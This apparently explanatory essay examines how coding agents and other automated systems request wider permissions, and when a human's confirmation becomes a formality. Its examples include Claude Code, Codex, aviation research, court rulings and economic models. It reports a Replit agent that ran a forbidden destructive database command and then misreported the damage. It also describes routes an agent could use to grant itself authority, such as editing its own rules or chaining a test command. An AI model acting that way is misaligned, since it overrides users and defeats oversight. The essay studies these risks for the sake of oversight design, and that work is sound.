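# AI Systems That Can Recommend More Authority for Themselves but Cannot Grant It

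## What it means for a system to ask for more authority

Some automated systems can recommend widening their own permissions, but a person has to confirm the change before it takes effect. Researchers first worked on the idea for aircraft cockpits. It is now an ordinary part of AI coding agents, which use a language model to edit files and run commands on a user's computer. The arrangement is a middle ground between people setting all of a machine's limits and the machine setting its own.

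Suppose a user asks Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, to fix a bug, and the agent is ready to run the project's automated tests. In Manual mode, it stops and shows a prompt with a short description ("Run the test suite"), the exact command (`npm test`) and a question about whether to proceed. The user can answer "Yes", "Yes, and don't ask again for: npm test *", or "No". Some prompts also offer a switch to "auto mode", in which a separate program called a classifier reviews actions in the user's place.

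Both answers run the tests, and for the first minute or so they look the same on the screen. After a plain "Yes", the prompt comes back the next time. "Don't ask again" also saves a rule in a settings file that applies to every future session in that repository (the folder that holds the project and its history). The asterisk in the rule stands for any text, so the rule covers `npm test` followed by anything.

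The two answers differ in authority, meaning what a system may do without asking. Capability, meaning what it is able to do, stays the same, since the agent was able to run `npm test` before anyone answered. A plain "Yes" is a one-off approval, which ends when the action is done. "Don't ask again" creates standing authority, which is permission for a whole class of future actions that lasts until someone withdraws it or it expires. A system makes an expansion request when it recommends an increase in its own standing authority. The human's yes is the confirmation, and the grant is the act that changes what the system may do, in this case writing the rule to the file.

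A user's confirmation and the grant that follows can differ in scope, even though they happen almost together. When the user says "don't ask again" to several commands chained together, Claude Code saves a separate rule for each part that needs approval, up to five rules from one keypress. A similar-looking approval for editing files lasts only until the session ends. If the prompt cannot display everything a standing rule would allow, Claude Code omits the option to create one and offers only a one-time approval.

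In Claude Code, the model only tries to run a command, and the dialog adds the offer of a standing rule. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, can propose a standing rule itself, according to *Rules*, a page of the product's documentation. Codex works inside a sandbox, which restricts which files it can change and whether it can reach the network. When a command has to run outside the sandbox, Codex sends an escalation request and can include a proposed rule with it. The rule consists of the opening words of a command, so a rule for `gh pr view` covers every command that begins with those three words. If the user accepts, Codex writes the rule to a file and future runs skip the prompt. OpenAI tells users to review the suggested wording carefully before accepting.

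The model also receives instructions on how to ask, which Hurd (2026) revised in February in *fix(core) Request Rule guidance tweak*, a small change to Codex's code. The model has to phrase its justification as a short question, for example whether the user wants to download and install the project's dependencies. It may also propose a rule that would let it handle similar requests later without escalating again. Before Hurd's revision, the instructions had it propose one every time. The rule should be "categorical and reasonably scoped", which excludes prefixes as broad as `python3`, and the model must never propose one for a destructive command such as `rm`, which deletes files. Under both versions, the model drafts the reason for the expansion and its extent, and the user responds to that draft.

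How much authority a system asks for deserves as much attention as why it asks. *Auto-review of agent actions without synchronous human oversight* (Trębacz, Arnesen and colleagues, 2026) reports that a sizable minority of Codex users inside OpenAI had rules allowing every command that starts with `python`. Python is a general-purpose programming language, so such a rule lets the agent run, outside the sandbox, more or less any program it can write.

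A grant can also be smaller than the request. *Add request permissions tool* (Mousseau, 2026) gave Codex a way to ask for additional permissions while working. The program through which the user answers then sends back the approved subset, so an agent that requests two permissions may receive only one.

Switching to auto mode is a different kind of change, because it replaces the reviewer, the person or program that answers requests. OpenAI has a similar feature called Auto-review, in which a second AI agent answers Codex's escalation requests. OpenAI describes it as "a reviewer swap, not a permission grant", since the editable folders, network settings and protected paths stay the same. That is correct under the definitions above, because the agent still has to ask a reviewer. It may still feel like a grant to the user, because commands now run outside the sandbox without the user hearing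 about them.

### Who may start a change, and who may complete it

Either the machine or a human may start a change in the machine's autonomy, and either may complete it, which makes four possible arrangements.

A human can both propose more authority for an AI system and grant it. For example, a Claude Code user can open the permissions menu and add a rule for `npm test` without a proposal from the agent. *Adaptive Automation* (Inagaki, 2003), a survey of how people and machines trade control, gives a similar example of airline pilots who steer by hand during takeoff and turn navigation over to the automation in cruise.

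Alternatively, the system proposes and the human confirms, as with the rules that Codex suggests.

In another arrangement, the system acts unless the human objects. Inagaki describes a ground-collision avoidance system for combat aircraft that first gives a "pull-up" warning. The computer does nothing more if the pilot pulls up hard, but if the pilot fails to respond, it takes control and flies the manoeuvre itself.

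Finally, the system can both start and approve the change without a human. Under what the field calls emergency logic, a critical event such as the detection of a missile at close range turns the automation on.

Confirmation and veto both give the human a say, but they differ when the human does nothing. A Codex agent waits for approval if its user has gone to lunch, whereas an automated system flies the plane away from the ground if the pilot has passed out. On the ten-level scale of automation that Sheridan and Verplank devised in 1978, the computer carries out its suggestion at level 5 if the human approves, and at level 6 it allows the human a limited time to veto before it acts. Inagaki treats the human as the final authority only at level 5 and below.

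In human-factors research, invocation authority is the power to decide when the level of automation changes. Earlier designers had tended to divide work between people and machines permanently, often using a 1951 list of what each did better. In 1974 a US Air Force-sponsored project at the University of Illinois began studying artificial intelligence in the cockpit. Inagaki recounts that the investigators were at first busy getting the technology to work, then ran into situations in which the pilot and the computer chose reasonable but conflicting courses of action. They concluded that many tasks did not need to be permanently assigned to either one and could pass between them as conditions changed, a scheme now called adaptive automation. Under this scheme, somebody has to decide when a task changes hands.

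One school held that only the human operator should decide. But the engineer William Rouse, whose work in the 1970s started the field, noted that people need help most when they are overloaded, which is when they have little attention left for setting it up. He concluded that in some cases the aid would have to start the change.

*Theory and Design of Adaptive Automation in Aviation Systems* (Parasuraman, Bahri and colleagues, 1992) described the idea that the machine proposes and the pilot consents in close to its present form. An adaptive system could select its own level of automation, and the pilot, acting as "an executive", would consent to that level. Designers envisaged action without consent only where a failure to act would have immediate and dire consequences. Parasuraman and colleagues acknowledged that nobody yet knew whether this would work, and that giving consent is itself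 a task for a pilot who may already have too many. They also quoted Rouse, who reported that pilots' reactions to the idea in 1974 and 1975 ranged from "thoughtful cautions to outright ridicule".

Clamann (2003), in *The Effects of Levels of Invocation Authority on Adaptive Automation*, tested whether having to respond to a computer's suggestions harms performance. Forty novices worked on a simulated air traffic control task while also monitoring gauges. Their performance on the gauges was used to measure workload and determine when the main task should switch between manual and automated control. In one trial the computer suggested each switch and the participant had to accept it; in the other the computer imposed it. Clamann expected the suggestions to hurt performance where the automation helped with analysis and decisions, but found no such effect. During automated periods, participants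 did better when the computer had suggested the automation than when it had imposed it. This is somewhat encouraging for systems that can recommend more authority for themselves but cannot grant it, though how well novices directed simulated traffic is little evidence of whether they would have turned down a bad suggestion.

Other laboratory results that Inagaki reviews are mixed, but two experiments fit Rouse's worry. In one, leaving the switch to people worked less well than leaving it to the computer when the workload could jump abruptly. In the other, tired people were less likely to turn the automation on even when they were supposed to.

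A change in authority can last longer with coding agents than in the cockpit research. Adaptive automation shifts control back and forth within a single flight, and the same logic that gives a task to the machine can return it to the pilot when the workload drops. A rule that a user saves from a permission prompt has no built-in way to be reversed, so it is still in place a month later, when the user may have forgotten it.

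### Levels of autonomy and the move between them

People often describe an AI agent's independence by assigning it a level. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (Feng, McDonald and Zhang, 2025) defines five levels, each by the role left to the user. It illustrates all five with the same request, for help understanding the economic impact of generative AI in the United States since 2022, and keeps the agent's model, tools and working environment the same throughout.

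| Level | Role of the user | How the work goes |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Operator | The user plans and does the research. The agent suggests search terms and summarises on request. |
| 2 | Collaborator | The two divide up a plan that the user can edit. The user can take over the agent's part at any time. |
| 3 | Consultant | The agent plans and does the work, and asks for direction along the way. The user can comment and request changes but may have no means of taking over. |
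| 4 | Approver | The agent turns to the user only when something blocks it, such as a missing password or a consequential step that needs sign-off. |
| 5 | Observer | The agent does everything. The user can read the activity log and press an emergency off-switch. |

Only the user's role varies in the example, so it supports Feng and colleagues' main claim that developers can choose an agent's autonomy separately from its capability. A very capable agent can operate at a low level of autonomy if it must consult its user before each action, and a less capable one can run on its own if the task is simple and well defined.

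A level describes a state, however, and an expansion request is an attempt to move from one state to another. The Claude Code user who answers "don't ask again" for `npm test` moves from approver toward observer for that command but remains an approver for most others. No single level describes that session well, and the session might look quite different after ten more prompts.

How easily an agent can move to a higher level of autonomy may matter more than its current level. Feng and colleagues suggest that a safety framework might rate a level 5 agent as dangerous because it can generate revenue on its own, and a level 4 agent as safer because it fails to. They argue that the two pose similar risks if the level 4 agent lacks only a simple approval from its user. One of their open questions about approvers is how a misaligned agent, one whose objective runs contrary to its user's, might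 exploit a user's inattention to gain more autonomy.

### Why designers let the system ask

Fixing the limits in advance doesn't reliably avoid the problem, because whoever sets them has to guess which commands a job will need, and the agent is usually the first to find out that the guess was wrong. In an illustrative snapshot of Codex in use inside OpenAI, Trębacz and colleagues count 720 actions out of 10,000 that needed to go outside the sandbox. Many such actions are mundane, such as a network call or a short script, but under manual approval each of the 720 would have interrupted somebody. These interruptions take time and also reduce safety, because frustrated users switch to a "Full Access" mode in which the sandbox blocks nothing. An agent that can identify the particular rule blocking it gives the user something narrower to approve than full access.

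The request goes to a human because humans answer for the result. Shavit, Agarwal and colleagues argue in *Practices for Governing Agentic AI Systems*, an earlier OpenAI white paper, that at least one "human entity" should be accountable for every uncompensated direct harm an agent causes, so that someone has an incentive to prevent it. They count corporations as human entities, so the accountable party may not be the person who pressed "Yes". Still, a confirmation step puts the decision before someone who can bear consequences in a way that software alone cannot.

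These two reasons conflict. The agent knows more about what is blocking the work, but as Trębacz and colleagues point out, training it to complete the user's task creates pressure to treat an approval boundary as another obstacle. The human is responsible for the decision but often understands the command less well than the agent. It is therefore unclear whether the person who approves a request is really making the decision, and whether they would have refused an unsound one. It is also unclear how far anyone should trust a case for more authority written by the system that would receive it.

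## Who decides: recommending, granting and enforcing

A request for more authority involves three separate jobs: recommending the change, granting it, and enforcing the limits before and after. When Claude Code offers to stop asking about `npm test`, the dialog presents the recommendation, the user's answer triggers the grant, and the program checks each later command against the saved rules. The user takes part only in the granting, but a system that "cannot grant" itself authority also needs the recommending and enforcing to work.

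However persuasive a recommendation is, the system's permissions must stay the same until a reviewer accepts it. The reviewer must be free to refuse it or to grant less authority than the system recommended.

The system must not be able to grant itself authority. It can do so if it can edit its own rules file, answer its own approval prompts or pick its own reviewer, whatever the confirmation dialog looks like. The person who approves a request must also hold the authority they are granting, so an employee without access to the payroll database cannot approve an agent's request for that access.

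Enforcement means checking each action against what people have allowed and blocking any that they haven't. Without it, an AI system can still act after people refuse permission. *Authorization you build*, a UT Austin lecture on agent permissions, uses the example of a July 2025 incident on Replit, a platform for building software with AI. On the ninth day of a project, an agent ran a destructive database command even though the user had repeatedly told it not to change anything. The command wiped live records on about 1,200 executives and 1,200 companies, and the agent then wrongly reported that nobody could undo the damage. The user had clearly refused permission, but the agent still had working credentials for the live database, and no program was in place to block the command.

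### Rules the model learns and limits outside it

Most developers try to keep a model within its authority both by training it to respect limits and by building limits that hold whatever the model does.

Anthropic trains Claude on a document it calls a constitution. In the January 2026 version, Anthropic asks Claude to put a very high priority on not undermining appropriate human oversight during the current period of AI development, because a model may have mistaken beliefs or flawed values. Claude should not seek power in unauthorised ways, and should avoid high-stakes actions that the people it works for have prohibited or would prohibit if asked. This includes actions that nobody thought to list.

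In 2025, OpenAI added a section to its Model Spec, the corresponding document for its models, on agreeing a "scope of autonomy" with the user. The scope covers which sub-goals the model may pursue, which side effects are acceptable and when it must stop to ask. It also includes a time or condition at which the model stops work unless someone renews the approval. The rules that users save in coding agents usually don't expire.

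When a rule is trained into a model, the model has to enforce it on itself. Anthropic says it wants oversight because training may have gone wrong in ways nobody has noticed. If it has, it may also have failed to teach the model to respect oversight. A trained rule is therefore weakest when training has gone wrong, which is the situation the rule is meant to guard against.

PegasusAI Studio is an example of the other approach. Researchers at four American universities built it so that scientists could use coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, on shared research computers. *Pegasus AI Studio* (Thareja, Rynge and colleagues, 2026) explains that an agent can edit files in the user's workflow and data folders without asking, but a write anywhere else in the user's home directory always brings up a prompt. That directory holds the agent's configuration and the shell profile (a file of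 commands that run whenever the user opens a terminal). Changing either could alter what the agent may do. Without this rule, an agent with permission to edit files could use it to give itself permission for everything else.

The agent also always needs the user's approval to send a workflow to the shared machines, even if the user has switched off confirmation for routine commands. Thareja and colleagues call this default setting "approve". It sits between "assist", in which the agent only makes suggestions, and "autopilot", in which it acts without confirmation. They have not moved any class of action to autopilot.

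Studio relies on the permission mechanism built into each coding agent, which is outside the model. The agent runs under the user's own account, so the operating system would let it overwrite its configuration. The protection therefore depends on the agent's software recognising attempts to write to that configuration, including those made through shell commands. Keeping the rules under a separate account would be stricter. However, because the agent uses the user's identity, it never has more access to the shared machines than the user does.

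The evidence that this works comes from case studies, mostly by Studio's own developers. In one, an agent was helping to reconstruct the first image of a black hole when two runs failed. It traced the failures to missing software packages, rebuilt them with the user's approval and resubmitted the job, which finished without errors. The approvals worked there, but the agent cooperated, and none of the case studies involves an agent that tries to get around them.

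External limits also can't do everything. As the UT Austin lecture points out, an operating system cannot tell a right grade from a wrong one, so an agent with permission to publish grades still needs good judgment about which grades to publish. Self-granting is much easier to prevent, because a computer can readily check whether a program has tried to write to a particular file. There is little reason to leave that to the model's training.

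### Cases where the line is hard to draw

Even with good enforcement, it can be unclear who made a decision. For instance, Codex drafts rules for its user to approve. The user still grants the authority as long as they can see what the rule covers and change it. The draft's influence depends on the kind of approval it is for.

For one-off approvals, the UT Austin lecture recommends tying the human's approval to one exact effect. In its example, an agent requests approval to publish a make-up quiz for a single student. The request lists the course, the student, the opening and closing times, and a fingerprint of the questions (a short code that changes if the questions do). The approval works once and expires after fifteen minutes. If any detail has changed by the time the agent acts, the program stops and prepares a new request.

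A user who grants standing authority can't review the future actions themselves, because they do not exist yet. The user instead approves a description of them that the agent wrote.

A narrow request can also have a broad effect. `npm test` runs whatever command the project's configuration file lists under "test". An agent that is already allowed to edit the project's files can change that command and then run it under the saved rule without a prompt, so two modest permissions together let it run almost anything. A reviewer would have to know what the system can already do to notice this, and a prompt that shows only the new rule is little help. In Studio, an agent can rewrite a workflow freely but has to ask before submitting it, which blocks the equivalent route to Studio's shared machines.

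Some systems pass their authority to other systems. A coding agent may start several helper agents, and its user may never have heard of them. Judges on the Fifth Circuit, a US federal appeals court, discussed an old legal maxim about this at length in *Consumers' Research v. Federal Communications Commission* (2024). Under the maxim, someone who receives delegated power cannot ordinarily delegate it further. The reasoning is that whoever first delegated the power trusted a particular person, and might not know a stranger's ability and integrity. Lawyers recognised exceptions for routine tasks that involve no discretion and for cases in which the original document allowed further delegation.

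That rule is sensible for agents too. A helper that searches files hardly needs separate permission, but one that will deploy software to customers does. Anthropic's constitution applies a version of the rule to approvals. If another AI agent relays an approval that it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat it as a report that somebody approved. The authority to approve cannot grow as it is passed down a chain of agents.

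Silence is harder to interpret because it should sometimes count as consent, as when a ground-collision system takes over from an unresponsive pilot. Requests for standing authority are rarely so urgent and can wait until the user returns. According to the UT Austin lecture, a program should never treat an operator's absence as implied permission, and should instead stop and return a description of what it would do next.

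### Fourteen days of silence

American judges have argued for several years about a human institution with a similar design. The Federal Communications Commission (FCC), which regulates telecommunications, runs a fund that subsidises phone and internet service for rural areas, poor households, schools, libraries and rural hospitals. Telecom companies pay a percentage of their revenue, called the contribution factor, into the fund, and most pass the cost on to customers.

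Each quarter a private non-profit, the Universal Service Administrative Company, estimates what the programmes will cost, adds up telecommunications companies' revenue forecasts and submits both figures to the FCC. It has an interest in the outcome. According to the Fifth Circuit, FCC rules reserve nine of its nineteen board seats for the telecommunications industry and another seven for representatives of groups that receive the money.

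The FCC then publishes a proposed factor. Under its regulations, if it takes no action within fourteen days, the projections "shall be deemed approved by the Commission". For the first quarter of 2022, the company submitted its figures on 2 November 2021 and the FCC published a factor of 25.2% on 13 December. The FCC took no further action, so the charge counted as approved on 27 December.

Consumers' Research, a non-profit group, went to court, arguing among other things that the FCC had handed government power to a private company. Three judges rejected the challenge in March 2023, but the full Fifth Circuit reheard the case and ruled for the group in July 2024, with nine of sixteen judges in the majority.

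The majority wrote that a private body may help to govern only if officials have the final say, actually use it, and closely supervise the private body. The judges doubted that the FCC had the final say, because the company's projections could take legal effect without formal approval. In their view, the power to revise those projections was not enough. They wrote that Congress could not let Lockheed Martin set the defence budget by default, even if Congress could intervene to change it.

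The judges also doubted that the FCC used its power. Before the lawsuit, the FCC had never made a substantive change to the company's figures. It pointed to three alterations, but one only rounded a rate because some carriers' computers could not handle five decimal places, and the FCC had not initiated the other two. The judges found no documented process for checking the company's work, and they called this abdication in fact, regardless of what was written in the regulations. The Fifth Circuit did not strike down the scheme on this ground alone, but held that the company's role was unconstitutional in combination with the loose instructions Congress had given the FCC.

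The Supreme Court reversed that ruling by six votes to three in *Federal Communications Commission v. Consumers' Research* (2025). Justice Elena Kagan wrote for the majority that the company "plays an advisory role" and that the FCC alone decides. The FCC appoints the company's board, approves its budget and forbids it to make policy. If a rule is unclear, the company has to ask the FCC what it means.

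The majority thought the lower court had started its analysis too late in the process. By the time the fourteen-day period begins, the FCC has already reviewed the projections, revised or approved them, calculated the factor and published it. The fourteen days give the FCC a last chance to change its decision. If it does nothing, the decision it has already made stands.

The majority did not think it mattered how often the FCC approved the company's recommendations, because they could not take effect without the agency's approval, "regardless of how freely given". Kagan added that a high approval rate is hard to interpret. The FCC might not be paying attention, as Consumers' Research believed. But former commissioners had told the Court that the company shares its projections informally before submitting them, so any arguments may happen privately, before then. Or there may be little to argue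 about, because the rules leave the company little discretion.

This is a weaker endorsement of approval by silence than it first appears, because the majority relied on something the FCC did before the silence began. If an agent's proposed rule took effect after two weeks unless somebody objected, and nobody had looked at it beforehand, the same reasoning would not justify it. The two courts also disagreed about whether anyone checked the figures. The Fifth Circuit saw no sign of it, while the Supreme Court described a review as part of the normal procedure. Justice Neil Gorsuch's dissent did little to settle this. According to the Congressional Research Service's *FCC v. Consumers' Research* (2025), he focused on whether Congress had given the FCC too much freedom to raise money.

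The dispute then came back in a different form in the Fifth Circuit's *Consumers’ Research v. Federal Communications Commission* (2026). On 15 October 2026, three judges threw out the 38.1% factor for the last quarter of 2025. They held that the FCC had broken the Government Corporation Control Act by creating the company without specific authorisation from Congress, and that it had exceeded its authority by relying on the company to set the charge.

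Approval by silence was again in dispute, and NTCA (2026), a rural broadband association that intervened on the FCC's side, defended it in its brief. The judges decided the case only on the question of the company's creation and did not address the other arguments. Lide and Stokes (2026), in *Fifth Circuit Rules the FCC Lacked Authority to Create USAC*, see no reason the same logic would not apply to the charges for later quarters, which Consumers' Research has also challenged. The ruling may not last. Neenan (2026), in *FCC, Others Appeal Fifth Circuit Ruling Against USF Administrator*, reports that on 30 November, about a week before the decision was due to take effect, the FCC asked the full court of seventeen judges to rehear the case.

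The Supreme Court's account of who decides still stands, but the new ruling adds that whoever sets up an advisory arrangement must first have the authority to do so. Without that authority, the arrangement can be unlawful even if the adviser only advises. Companies that deploy agents could have a similar problem if a manager carefully reviews every request from an agent but was never entitled to connect it to the company's systems.

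### When a recommendation counts as the decision

European judges reached nearly the opposite conclusion about a different kind of recommendation. SCHUFA, a private German credit agency, calculates scores predicting whether people will repay their debts. It sells the scores to banks, which decide whether to lend. Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation gives people a right not to be subject to decisions based solely on automated processing if those decisions have legal or similarly significant effects on them. SCHUFA argued that it only produced scores and did not make decisions.

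The EU's Court of Justice disagreed in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), which lawyers usually call the SCHUFA judgment. It held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the bank "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to make, carry out or end a contract. In its press release, the court described such scoring as prohibited in principle, although the regulation allows exceptions.

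Law360's *Major EU AI Banking Ruling Will Reverberate Across Sectors* reports that the judges were worried about a gap in the law. If the score counted only as preparation, and only the bank's act counted as a decision, the credit agency could escape Article 22 even though its score had determined the outcome. A bank employee's signature on the refusal would be enough to take the whole process outside the rule.

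The answer then depends on how much the bank relies on the score. Verfassungsblog (2023), a site for legal scholarship, explains that the court took its description of this from the German court that had referred the case, which said that a poor score leads to a refusal in almost all cases. The court did not measure the bank's reliance itself or set a percentage at which reliance becomes strong.

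The US Supreme Court looked at formal power and treated the party whose approval is legally required as the one that decides, even if it always approves. The CJEU looked at actual influence and treated a recommendation as the decision if it is approved almost automatically. Economists draw a similar distinction between formal and real authority. But the Supreme Court was asking whether a private company held public power, whereas the CJEU was asking whether a person had lost protection against automated judgment.

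Article 14 of the EU's 2024 AI Act contains elements of both tests. Companies that build high-risk AI systems must design them so that people can oversee them effectively. The overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, interpret its output correctly, disregard or reverse that output, and stop the system. These are mostly formal powers. But the overseers must also be able to remain aware of automation bias, the tendency to follow a machine's recommendation without enough checking, and this requirement makes sense only if actual influence matters too. Under Article 26, organisations that use such systems must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

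The rule is stricter for systems that identify people remotely from their faces or other physical features. In most cases, at least two people must separately verify a match before anyone acts on it.

These duties were due to apply to the uses that the Act lists as high-risk, such as credit scoring and hiring, from 2 August 2026. EU legislators agreed that year to postpone them until 2 December 2027. They also moved the start date for AI in regulated products, such as medical devices, from 2 August 2027 to 2 August 2028. An ordinary coding agent will usually fall outside both groups.

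Article 14 is best read as a test of whether overseers could understand and refuse what the machine recommends. It sets no minimum for how often they must refuse. If a user accepts every rule an agent proposes for a year, the user made all of those decisions by the Supreme Court's test, while by the CJEU's test the agent's proposals probably determined them. Under Article 14's approach, the year of acceptances would not settle the question, which would also depend on whether the user understood the rules and had a realistic chance to refuse them.

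## When a confirmation is only a formality

A confirmation is a formality if the reviewer would have given it whether or not the request was sound. An unsound request is one that a well-informed reviewer would refuse, such as a rule for running tests that would also let the agent publish the code. If a user accepts every rule an agent proposes over a year, the saved rules don't show whether the user read each one and found nothing wrong or pressed "Yes" without looking.

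Neither the time a reviewer takes nor how often they approve is enough to tell whether a confirmation is only a formality. An experienced engineer may reject a rule for `python3` in half a second because the problem is obvious. A conscientious novice may study the same rule for five minutes and approve it without knowing what it allows, and that approval is a formality even if it is sincere. If all of an agent's requests are sound, a reviewer who reads each one and would refuse a bad one will still approve them all.

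A confirmation can be a formality even when the user's trust in the agent is justified. After 500 sound requests, a user may reasonably approve the next one without reading it, but they would approve an unsound request the same way. Their protection comes from the agent's track record, and confirming adds none. If the agent changes, for instance because its developer replaces the underlying model, confirming requests this way will not reveal the change.

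When someone defers to an expert, their confirmation can be a formality for some faults and a real check on others. A homeowner who accepts an electrician's wiring plan would probably have accepted a faulty one, but would refuse a plan that cost twice the budget. Similarly, a user who cannot read shell commands may still notice that an agent is requesting access to a folder of tax returns.

Some reviewers have no power to give a different answer. *Strange Loops* (Brennan-Marquez, Levy and Susser, 2019) describes a clerk at a motor vehicle office who turns away a driver for bringing a digital insurance card instead of a paper one. The driver may think a good argument would help, but the clerk cannot make exceptions. Similarly, EU guidance on Article 22, the rule in the SCHUFA case, doesn't count a person as involved in a decision if they routinely apply the machine's output "without any actual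 influence on the result".

According to *Designing Human-AI Collaborative Science* (2026), approval is substantive only when the person can inspect the evidence and the objections, ask for further checks, and override or escalate the recommendation. The clerk lacks these powers. Giving them to reviewers solves only part of the problem, because many users of coding agents have most of them and still press "Yes" without reading what they are approving.

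### What the approval rate leaves out

Suppose an agent makes 1,000 requests, of which 30 are unsound. A careful reviewer refuses 27 of the unsound requests and, by mistake, 3 sound ones. A careless reviewer refuses 30 requests at random. Both approve 97% of requests, but the careful reviewer lets through 3 unsound ones and the careless reviewer lets through about 29, because only about one of the 30 random refusals is likely to be of an unsound request.

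| | Careful reviewer | Random reviewer | Reviewer who approves everything |
|---|---|---|---|
| Approval rate | 97% | 97% | 100% |
| Unsound requests refused, out of 30 | 27 | about 1 | 0 |
| Sound requests refused, out of 970 | 3 | about 29 | 0 |
| Catch rate | 90% | 3% | 0% |
| False refusals, as a share of sound requests | 0.3% | 3% | 0% |

Judging a reviewer requires both the catch rate and the rate of false refusals, because a reviewer could catch 100% of unsound requests by refusing everything, which would also block 970 sound requests.

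The random reviewer refuses sound and unsound requests at the same rate, 3%, which meets the definition of a formality. Its approval gives no information about a request, because the chance that the request is unsound is 3% both before and after. After the careful reviewer's approval, that chance falls to about 0.3%. Most real reviewers fall somewhere in between, so a confirmation can be more or less of a formality.

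The approval rate also depends on how many of the agent's requests are sound. If only 3 of 1,000 were unsound, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.7% of all requests and, judged by that rate alone, would look more like a rubber stamp than the random reviewer does at 97%.

An ordinary log of approvals doesn't contain the catch rate, because nobody has marked which requests were unsound. *Agent Reliability Profiles in Financial Services* (2026) proposes that a firm should supply evidence if it says that a human approves its agent's actions, including how long reviewers take, how often they edit or reject proposals, and whether they notice harmless but wrong proposals that testers have planted. Only the planted errors measure the catch rate directly, since a reviewer could take a long time and reject proposals at random without spotting errors. If the approvals turn out to be a formality, the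 person listed as an approver is really an observer on the scale that Feng and colleagues use, and the agent is in practice one level more autonomous than its settings indicate.

### Why a sensible person approves without reading

*Formal and Real Authority in Organizations* (Aghion and Tirole, 1997) shows that people can rubber-stamp decisions without being lazy. It distinguishes formal authority, the right to decide, from real authority, effective control over the decision. Someone with formal authority can largely lose real authority by being less informed than the person who makes the recommendation.

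In their model, a principal (such as a chief executive) employs an agent (such as a division manager) to find a project. There are at least three possible projects, which look identical at first. One is best for the principal and one is best for the agent, though these may be the same project. At least one is so bad for each of them that neither would choose blindly. Both can investigate, which takes time and effort. The principal learns the facts with probability E and the agent with probability e.

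The principal has the formal authority, and three things can happen:

- With probability E, the principal knows the facts and picks the project that is best for the principal, whatever the agent recommends.
- With probability (1 − E)e, only the agent knows the facts. The agent proposes the project that is best for the agent, and the principal accepts.
- With probability (1 − E)(1 − e), neither knows, and nothing goes ahead.

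If E is 0.2 and e is 0.9, the principal makes an informed choice 20% of the time. The agent in effect decides 72% of the time (0.8 × 0.9), even though the principal always has the final say. In the remaining 8% of cases, there is no project.

The principal's approval rate would be close to those of the two reviewers above. Suppose the principal is informed about 20% of proposals, and both sides favour the same project 85% of the time. The principal overrules a proposal only when informed and in disagreement, which happens for 0.2 × 0.15 = 3% of proposals. The principal therefore approves 97% of proposals but catches only a fifth of those that an informed principal would have rejected.

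It is rational here for an uninformed principal to accept the agent's proposal unread, because the alternatives are worse. The agent proposes its own favourite project, which is worth αB to the principal on average, where B is what the principal's own favourite would be worth to it and α is a number between 0 and 1 that measures how closely their interests match. Refusing yields nothing, and choosing a project blindly is likely to yield a loss.

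In the model, the value of checking more is also easy to calculate: each unit increase in E is worth (1 − αe)B. This value rises with the stake, B, and falls as the agent becomes better informed or more closely aligned with the principal. With α at 0.85, it is 0.575B if the agent knows the facts half the time, but only 0.235B if it knows them 90% of the time. A rational principal therefore has less reason to check a good adviser, and confirmation can gradually become a formality as a result.

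All this depends on the model's assumption that the agent's favourite project never leaves the principal worse off than having no project, even when the two disagree. Aghion and Tirole point out that if one of the plausible projects would lose money, an uninformed principal should withhold approval until the agent supplies checkable evidence that rules out that project.

Expansion requests often violate this assumption, because a bad rule can leave the user much worse off than no rule. If 3% of requests are unsound, approving all of them unread is better than refusing all of them only if an unsound request does less than about 32 times as much harm as a sound one does good. If each sound rule saves a minute, the break-even point is about half an hour of lost time per unsound rule. Losing a live database, as the Replit user did, is far worse than that.

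It is also not obvious what an AI system's interests are. *Anticipatory Human Oversight of Agentic AI* (2026) finds that the vocabulary of principals and agents carries over easily to AI, but theories built around human delegation translate only imperfectly. The model still applies if the AI doesn't want anything, as long as what the system tends to propose differs from what the user would choose if informed. The pressure to finish tasks that Trębacz and colleagues describe could produce such a difference.

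### What makes reviewers less informed

Overload lowers E. Aghion and Tirole extend the model to a principal with many subordinates, each of whom takes up some of the principal's attention. For illustration, a reviewer with time to check 20 requests a day can cover 20% of them if 100 arrive. If 400 arrive, E falls to 0.05, and the agents' share of the decisions rises from 72% to 85.5%. Human reviewers of automated decisions often work under such pressure. The Ford School's *Green describes practical problems with algorithm oversight* (2025) quotes Ben Green, a professor there, on overseers with many cases and a tight schedule. *Intelligent AI Delegation* (2026) treats as an open question how many AI agents one expert can reliably oversee before fatigue sets in.

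Aghion and Tirole find that some overload is desirable in human organisations, because employees investigate more if they expect their boss to be too busy to overrule them. They note that the boss couldn't get the same effect by promising to play golf, because nobody would believe it. There is no obvious reason why a coding agent would search harder for the right command because its user is busy, so with AI, overload probably still has its drawbacks without much of the benefit.

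Urgency has a similar effect, since a principal who must decide quickly investigates only briefly. Aghion and Tirole give the example of company directors who first get involved when the annual report arrives, when they can do little except approve it. An agent whose project would be rejected after a proper review may even gain by proposing it late.

More time doesn't help a reviewer who cannot understand the request. *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) warns that when an AI system is far more capable than its overseers, it may understand them better than they understand it, which undermines the monitoring that delegation relies on. E would then be low even for a reviewer who handles only one request a day.

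Adding reviewers can also backfire. Aghion and Tirole show that total checking can fall when several principals share its benefit, because each has a reason to leave the work to the others. It can also rise, if thorough checking takes a lot of effort for any one person. The EU's rule that two people must separately verify a biometric match at least makes it harder for each to rely on the other.

*The Allocation of Decision Authority to Human and Artificial Intelligence* (Athey, Bryan and Gans, 2020) adapted the model to a person working alongside an AI. In one version, the person has the final say but accepts the AI's recommendation if their own investigation turns up nothing. As the AI improves, the person has less reason to investigate and may "fall asleep at the wheel".

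The effect can be large. With the paper's simplest cost function, if the AI's choice is worth 80% as much to the person as their own, raising the AI's chance of knowing the answer from 50% to 90% lowers the person's own chance from 60% to 28%. The AI then in effect decides 65% of cases instead of 20%, although no one's formal authority has changed. Athey and colleagues conclude that a company may sometimes do better with a less reliable AI, or with one whose recommendations its staff dislike, because either keeps the staff alert. In their model, the employee's interests differ from the company's, but the AI's do not. The fall in effort doesn't depend on that difference and requires only that the AI's recommendations be worth something to the person who receives them.

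### Whether a formality is worse than no confirmation

So far a formality looks merely useless. Some critics of human oversight argue that it does harm, and their case can be set out in four premises:

1. A formality stops unsound requests only by luck.
2. When something goes wrong, people blame whoever confirmed the action, which takes pressure off those who built and deployed the system.
3. Until something goes wrong, other people assume that the confirmation works, so they take fewer precautions or allow riskier systems.
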